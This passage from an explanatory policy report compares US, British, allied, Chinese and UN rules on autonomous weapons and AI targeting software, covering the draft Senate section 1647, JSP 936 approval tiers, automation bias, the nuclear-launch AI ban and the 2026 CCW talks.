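- allow manual control if an enemy jams or deceives it, with the same qualification;
- show operators enough about its status and logic for them to understand and oversee it;
- keep records of target selection, the system's logic and the operators' actions, so that investigators can review an attack.

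With those records, investigators could calculate how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected.

The Pentagon's operational test director would have to ensure that each system works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon bought it. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that director's office by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central repository of malfunctions and near misses, modelled on aviation safety reporting. The repository would include cases in which software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. If Maven proposed a school as a target and an analyst rejected it, the incident would arguably belong there.

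### How it differs from the directive

The Arms Control Association says the text codifies the existing review process. Most of the review criteria are the same, but several other features would change.

| | Directive 3000.09 | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Three senior officials, who must all agree | The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
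| First review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Length of approval | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Targeting software | Not covered | Covered if it supports certain decisions on lethal attacks |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Must still meet the design and testing rules | Outside the section's design, testing and review rules |

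Reviewing weapons before the prototype stage would be a real improvement. But the under secretary for policy would lose his vote, and the vice chairman would become an adviser. The main reviewer would be Emil Michael, whom Hegseth also told to set up the Barrier Removal Board. The Pentagon could keep its three approvals as a matter of policy, though the statute wouldn't require it to. (Another clause still mentions the under secretary for acquisition in reviews before deployment, so the drafters may not have settled this.)

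Extending the rules to targeting software could matter even more. The section covers AI that helps validate a target, which it defines to include verifying the target's identity and status, the check that failed at Minab. But it also exempts "systems that are not weapon systems", and Pentagon lawyers could cite that exception to exclude Maven. The committee presumably meant to cover targeting software, so it should remove the contradiction.

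One definition could weaken the existing rules. Under it, a weapon would not count as autonomous solely because its terminal guidance, which steers it in the last part of its flight, finds and tracks a "target class" that an operator chose. That is nearly the opposite of the directive's rule on specific target groups. A service could claim that the drones hunting a scattered tank formation were using terminal guidance to find the class "enemy tanks". Applying the term to a search of 300 square kilometres would be a very broad reading, but section 1647 doesn't define terminal guidance.

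Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't address the directive's waiver, so it is also unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive the review. The text's closing provisions may make a waiver unnecessary, because they say that nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of AI-based capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. If so, no official would have to sign anything or tell Congress. Had the section been law in February 2026, the Pentagon could have relied on that provision from the first day of the Iran war.

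### The ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons

Section 1647 would forbid the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and only another statute could create an exception. The ban would be stronger than section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, which only states what AI "should not" do. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023.

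Like the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, the ban covers the decision but not the information and advice behind it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced on 2 June, would go further by banning AI from nuclear targeting. That would keep AI out of some of the planning that shapes a President's options, but if read broadly, the bill might also exclude software that catches planners' mistakes. The committee left her proposal out.

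### The rival bills

Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam supplied much of the committee's language. Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), already contained the qualification about system design. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, write that his provision would effectively override President Trump's order to update the directive, by blocking the removal of humans from the "kill chain". That overstates its effect, because the Pentagon could still update the directive and approve weapons that select their own targets. Kelly voted against the whole defence bill because of its cost and the President's conduct over Iran.

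Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *HALO Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would therefore cover drones and missiles whose targets an operator has selected. Section 1647 mostly leaves those weapons to the directive.

Senator Elissa Slotkin also introduced a bill. The Arms Control Association judged the committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than the proposals from Slotkin and other Democratic senators. The text would ban using AI to monitor people in the United States, except where the law already permits it. That exception wouldn't satisfy Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who complained that existing law permits too much.

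Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) proposed a standard of "appropriate levels of human command responsibility". The House's version of the defence act uses a similar idea and would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the House committee also wanted to extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection.

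The House version leaves far more to the Pentagon than the Senate's. But its requirement for a named person is easy to check, and it might have been useful after Minab, because the public still doesn't know who approved the target there.

### Where the bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate's version had stalled eight days earlier, when a motion to begin debate fell short of the 60 votes it needed, at 50 to 46. Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of defence spending, not to the rules on AI.

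Committee staff began negotiating a compromise in September. The leaders of the two committees planned to meet on it for the first time in late November, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The paper described a final act as likely, but not before December, and President Trump could veto it.

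By early December there was no public report of an agreed text, so none of the provisions on autonomous weapons was certain to survive. Even a provision in both versions could be dropped. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that the House committee's chairman doubted the final act would give the armed forces major new rights to repair their own equipment, although both chambers had included them. The two versions differ more on autonomous weapons than on repair rights.

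Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish work on them by 3 January 2027. Reed, who wrote the original proposal with Coons, is in line to chair the Senate committee in the new Congress and could propose it again.

### Whether Congress should fix the rules in law

Opponents of codification can cite flaws in the draft itself. If Congress enacted the loose definition of terminal guidance, the Pentagon could apply a stricter one in its own policy, but only Congress could correct the law. The three-year approval period is also too long for a model that engineers retrain every month and needlessly short for a missile that never changes.

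The rules could also slow the fielding of weapons. If a hypothetical 300 systems fell under the section, renewing each approval every three years would mean 100 reviews a year, or about two a week, on top of reviews of new weapons. Officials would have to rush the reviews or make troops wait, and a smaller testing office would make both more likely.

Supporters reply that Congress can't oversee a standard nobody has defined. Under the existing duties, a senator could learn, for example, that the Pentagon approved five autonomous weapons last year, but not whether any of those approvals was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) refers to the clause against using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Enacting that phrase wouldn't solve the problem, because the Pentagon would still decide which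 levels were appropriate, and the clause might not ban any particular weapon.

The case for legislation is much stronger for duties that Congress can check and that don't require it to predict technology. Congress could require the Pentagon to name the responsible commander, keep records of each attack, report near misses and disclose every waiver and extension. These duties would delay few weapons and still make sense if the software changed completely. Detailed testing rules and classes of weapon are better left in a directive that the Pentagon can correct quickly, provided it has to explain each change.

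Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a more prescriptive law could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. The Senate text is labeled temporary but has no end date. A short expiry would deal with outdated rules, but it would also let unrelated disputes block their renewal. If a law on human judgment had needed renewal in 2026, it might have lapsed because senators disagreed about Iran.

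## Britain's approval process and the commitments states share

Britain has no statute on human judgment over weapons either. Its rules are ministry policy, which a defence secretary can change without a vote in Parliament. They cover more than Directive 3000.09 does, because a single British document applies to weapons, the software that finds their targets and some personnel software.

### How a British project gets approved

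JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI that the ministry develops or buys for a defence need. Its examples include programs that recognise objects in surveillance images or draft courses of action, so it would cover a British equivalent of Maven. It does not cover ordinary office tools when the risk is low.

A project team must assess the ethical risks at the start, and again if a material change to the project alters them. The team rates each use of AI by the combined likelihood and severity of harm, and the rating determines who must approve it.

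- **Minor or moderate:** the organisation running the project, such as the Army or the Royal Navy, which may delegate the decision further down.
- **Major:** a body that acts for the whole ministry, such as its committees on military requirements and investment.
- **Severe or critical:** the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers "by exception".

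JSP 936 doesn't define the exceptions, so a project with the highest rating might never reach a minister. It singles out for special attention AI "in kinetic effects", meaning AI used in physical attacks. But whether such a project goes to the highest level for approval still seems to depend on its rating, and a service could approve a weapon rated moderate without outside approval.

Each of these organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the checks exist and that somebody is accountable for each system. When a system moves from development into use, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. Every year, each organisation's executive board must send the second permanent under secretary a statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. If a system in use starts to behave outside acceptable bounds, the forces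 must withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it.

The cover note calls much of this an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, went through the requirements and still found practical difficulties in applying them. The guidance on how teams should choose a rating is in the second part of JSP 936, which is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics project with the ministry's research laboratory.

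### The risk left after safeguards

A British team rates the *residual* risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". This is normal in risk management, but it can be misleading when the main safeguard is a person checking a machine.

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Its developers plan for analysts to check every target and expect them to catch 90 of the errors, leaving 10. They therefore rate the risk as moderate, and their own service approves the program. In a fast campaign, the analysts catch only half of the errors, leaving 50. The risk is five times what the service accepted, and the decision might have gone to a more senior official if the developers had used the real figure. Monitoring is compulsory once a system is in use, so someone could discover this and raise the rating, but perhaps only after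 the strikes.

JSP 936 addresses automation bias mostly through recommendations. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice. It requires monitoring of a system's performance, but only recommends that an expert make extra checks on AI output that supports risky decisions and that operators have other sources to compare with the machine's advice. It also only recommends independent ethics assurance for the riskiest projects.

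The team may "tailor" even a compulsory requirement if it can't be met for a particular kind of AI, after assessing and managing the extra risk. The provision doesn't name an official who must sign, set an expiry date or require a report to Parliament.

### British and American approval compared

| | American senior review | JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Autonomous weapons, unless exempt | Most AI with a defence purpose, including targeting software |
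| What sends a case to senior officials | The kind of weapon and how forces will use it | The residual ethical risk |
| Who approves | Three officials, who must all agree | One of three levels, depending on the rating |
| When | Before formal development and before fielding | At the outset, and after material changes |
| How to skip a step | A waiver from the deputy secretary | Tailoring, with a risk assessment |
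| Who hears about it | Congress receives reports | The second permanent under secretary receives annual statements |

An American service can avoid review by the three officials by classing a drone as semi-autonomous. The British process would still cover that drone, but a British team could avoid review by senior officials by rating its risk as moderate.

The American drone swarm sent after a tank formation that then scattered would probably have been handled differently under British rules. JSP 936 would have applied whether or not the drones were autonomous, and the team would have had to set out, for every agreed context of use, where people were involved and who was ultimately accountable. If the brigade then wanted the drones to search for the missing tanks, this would arguably be a new context, and someone would have to re-examine how people controlled the drones. The American directive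 depends more on the brigade recognising that its weapon has changed class, though neither set of rules would help much if the brigade had only two minutes to decide.

The Pentagon's system has the clear advantages of public criteria and three officials from different offices who can each withhold approval. JSP 936 is better suited to software that does not fire weapons, the kind in dispute at Minab and in Gaza.

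### Context-appropriate human involvement

JSP 936 is based on "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer to the Pentagon's standard. It says people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement" over the system's whole life. The ministry's 2022 AI policy said this could mean a person supervising the weapon in real time or people setting its limits beforehand. The loitering munitions searching the coast for radars could therefore count as being under meaningful human control in Britain, although they do not under a strict reading of the term.

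So Britain has adopted the stricter-sounding phrase but gives it a meaning close to the Pentagon's. The ministry also refuses to list acceptable and unacceptable systems, because it says compliance depends on how a system does something, not what it does. It accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but thinks it much more likely that a team could find a way.

The ministry relied on the same idea in January 2026, when it awarded contracts for AI targeting and repeated that people would be involved in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The campaign group Drone Wars UK called the ministry's claims "vague to the point of meaninglessness", Computer Weekly reports. The criticism fits the ministry's wording, which is as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's. It applies less to JSP 936, which at least requires a team to record who is involved and where,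 although the public doesn't see that record.

### Whether Britain will let AI choose targets

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering whether to relax the requirement that people take part in choosing targets. One of them told the newspaper that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said on the record that Britain must be able to remove the person from the process when necessary, according to the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos (2026).

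Carns also said that this did not conflict with official policy and that Britain would go on following strict rules. He was probably right about the policy, because if setting limits in advance counts as human control, British rules already allow a weapon to choose its own targets within those limits. Carns pointed out that some British missiles can already find and attack targets with little human intervention. His remarks were newsworthy because a minister was openly defending wider use of this autonomy. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing people from targeting altogether could seriously strain existing legal frameworks.

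David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sympathises with Carns's remarks. In 2014 he chaired a commission that doubted whether autonomous weapons could reliably tell civilians from fighters or judge proportionality. He has since changed his mind, according to a summary of his Guardian interview on Mail.ru News (2026). He thinks software could check whether a target is lawful and correctly identified, and whether striking it is likely to kill civilians. He wants developers to build such checks into future weapons, with people keeping some form of control. These checks would help if a drone's sensors detected a school bus, but they would not have protected the school at Minab if the software had relied on the same out-of-date record as the officers.

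By early December there was no public sign that Britain had rewritten its policy under its new prime minister, Andy Burnham. His government has concentrated on acquiring more AI. On 24 August it signed a deal that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and on 22 September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, warn that such rapid investment could undermine British security without safeguards such as mandatory testing.

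JSP 936 requires the Responsible AI Senior Officer to be satisfied that any foreign AI or data Britain uses meets British policy. It also requires tests across the conditions in which a system will operate, so a model that learned to recognise Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields would need testing for wherever Britain planned to use it.

Britain is building a Digital Targeting Web to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its forces. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the web's success depends on organisation and trust as well as technology. An earlier RUSI paper, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, recommends changing who may approve what so that forces can act faster, along with strong legal and ethical safeguards. Like the Trump administration's lower authorisation levels, delegating approval would keep a person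 in each decision but rely more on junior officers, who may have less access to the intelligence.

### British intelligence in other countries' strikes

British law regulates how the intelligence agencies collect information more closely than how allies use it. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister and a senior judge must normally both approve a warrant to intercept communications. The Act also requires safeguards when agencies share intercepted material abroad. But the judge's approval does not cover any strike that the material may later support.

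Noor Khan, whose father died in an American drone strike in Pakistan, argued in court that GCHQ staff who supplied locations for such strikes might be committing a crime. In 2014 the Court of Appeal declined to rule on this, largely because it would have had to judge the conduct of the United States. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee later examined the intelligence behind a 2015 British strike in Syria that killed a British member of Islamic State. It complained that the government had withheld the documents ministers had seen before deciding.

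Gaza raises the same problem on a larger scale. Overton (2026), in *UK Gaza spy flights may hold evidence of attacks on civilians*, reports that Britain flew more than 600 surveillance missions over or near the territory. He asks what the aircraft recorded and what Britain shared, which the government will not reveal. No public evidence shows that an Israeli targeting program used the footage. If one did, JSP 936 would offer little protection, because it recommends that officers check "as far as possible" how partners will use British-developed AI and its data, and it wasn't written for ordinary surveillance footage.

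### What allies have promised one another

In October 2021, NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI as part of its first AI strategy. Members agreed that military AI should be lawful, accountable, explainable and traceable, reliable, governable and as free as possible from unintended bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The accountability principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the Pentagon's wording.

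The principles are not legally binding. When Britain issued JSP 936 in 2024, a NATO board on data and AI was developing a certification standard, which could turn a principle into a test that a product passes or fails. But NATO can't make members apply the standard to national weapons, and members don't have to publish how they comply.

The United States tried to spread similar rules beyond NATO. In November 2023 it published the final version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and train staff to resist automation bias. They should also be able to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including Britain but not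 China or Russia.

It is unclear how committed the United States still is to the declaration it wrote. A government can ignore a non-binding text without formally withdrawing, and the Trump administration has shown less interest in such agreements. The clearest evidence comes from the summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. The next year, China did not join the 61 states that backed a more detailed document in Seoul. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on human responsibility, testing and chains of command, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

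These texts still help a small country write its first policy by giving its officials a list of questions to ask. They do much less to restrain the states with the most advanced weapons.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Since then, debate has mostly been about a two-part approach that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others.

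According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but left open whether it would be binding. This presumably made consensus easier, since governments could agree to the wording without knowing whether they would have to follow it.

Seven countries, led by Brazil, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked the plan. Russia's procedural objections also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, The News International's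 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

The compromise came after 4 a.m. on 21 November. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed chance to start negotiations at once. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people.

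Both reactions are reasonable. States took more than a decade to move from discussing rules to drafting them, but those opposed to a treaty made no concession they couldn't withdraw in 2028. Even if states agreed a protocol that November, it would bind only those that accepted it and would enter into force six months after 20 states had done so, in mid-2029 at the earliest.

Supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, as other governments did for the 1997 ban on landmines. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument, though some of them may not want a binding one. A treaty without the main military powers could still stigmatize the weapons and discourage their export. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and five of its European members have recently withdrawn because of the threat from Russia.

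### China's five conditions

China supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which makes its position sound close to that of the campaigners. Its working papers for the UN talks, in 2018 and 2022, show how little it would forbid. To be unacceptable, a weapon must have all of these characteristics:

- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes or exercises control at any time while it carries out its task;
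- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets;
- it learns by itself and develops beyond what people expected.

A drone that searches a town for soldiers and kills them, with no radio link to call it back, meets the first three conditions. It fails the fourth because it attacks only soldiers, and it fails the fifth if its software stays the same after launch. China's ban would therefore not cover it, although campaigners most want to outlaw this kind of weapon. Adding a way to call a weapon off would also take it outside the ban, even if the operator had only two seconds to use it.

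A weapon that met all five conditions would already be illegal in practice, because the law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks. It would also be useless to most commanders, who don't want a weapon they can't stop or one that may change in ways they didn't foresee. China could sign a treaty on these terms without giving up anything it was likely to build. In 2018 its diplomats also made clear that the ban they meant covered only use, so states could still develop such weapons.

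The 2022 paper's second category is "acceptable" weapons, which must always be under human control and which a person must be able to suspend at any time. Read literally, that is stricter than the American directive, which allows some weapons that nobody can recall. The drone in the town would be neither unacceptable nor acceptable, and the paper doesn't specify what rules would apply to it. Diplomats who want more from China could start by asking it to agree that states must restrict every weapon that doesn't meet its definition of "acceptable".

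### What binds, and who checks

| Commitment | Is it legally binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|
| The law of war | Yes, on every state | National authorities, and sometimes international courts |
| Reviews of new weapons under Article 36 | Yes, on parties to Additional Protocol I, including Britain, China and Russia | Each state reviews its own weapons |
| JSP 936 | Only on the ministry and its staff, as policy | The ministry |
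| NATO's principles | No | Each member, with advice from NATO |
| The Political Declaration and the summit texts | No | Nobody |
| The UN instrument planned for 2028 | Undecided | Undecided |

The binding duties that states share forbid indiscriminate attacks and require precautions for civilians, but they don't specify how long an officer must look at a target or whether a person must select it. States' promises are more specific about the roles of people and machines, but no outside body can enforce them.

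Even a binding rule on human control would be as hard to verify as the nuclear promises, because inspectors can't tell from a drone's hardware whether its software requires human approval before an attack. Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, apparently the first documented case of its kind in that war. Investigators who recover such a drone may be able to show what its software could do, but they would usually also need the operator's records to establish that nobody approved the attack.

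States could agree to keep those records and give them to an independent investigator after a disputed attack. Such an agreement would not prevent the attack, and a government could forge or withhold the records. But compliance would be easier to verify than a promise about every drone in storage, because investigators could compare the records with wreckage, radio intercepts and witness accounts. The US Senate's draft would require much the same records, but only for the Pentagon's own use.
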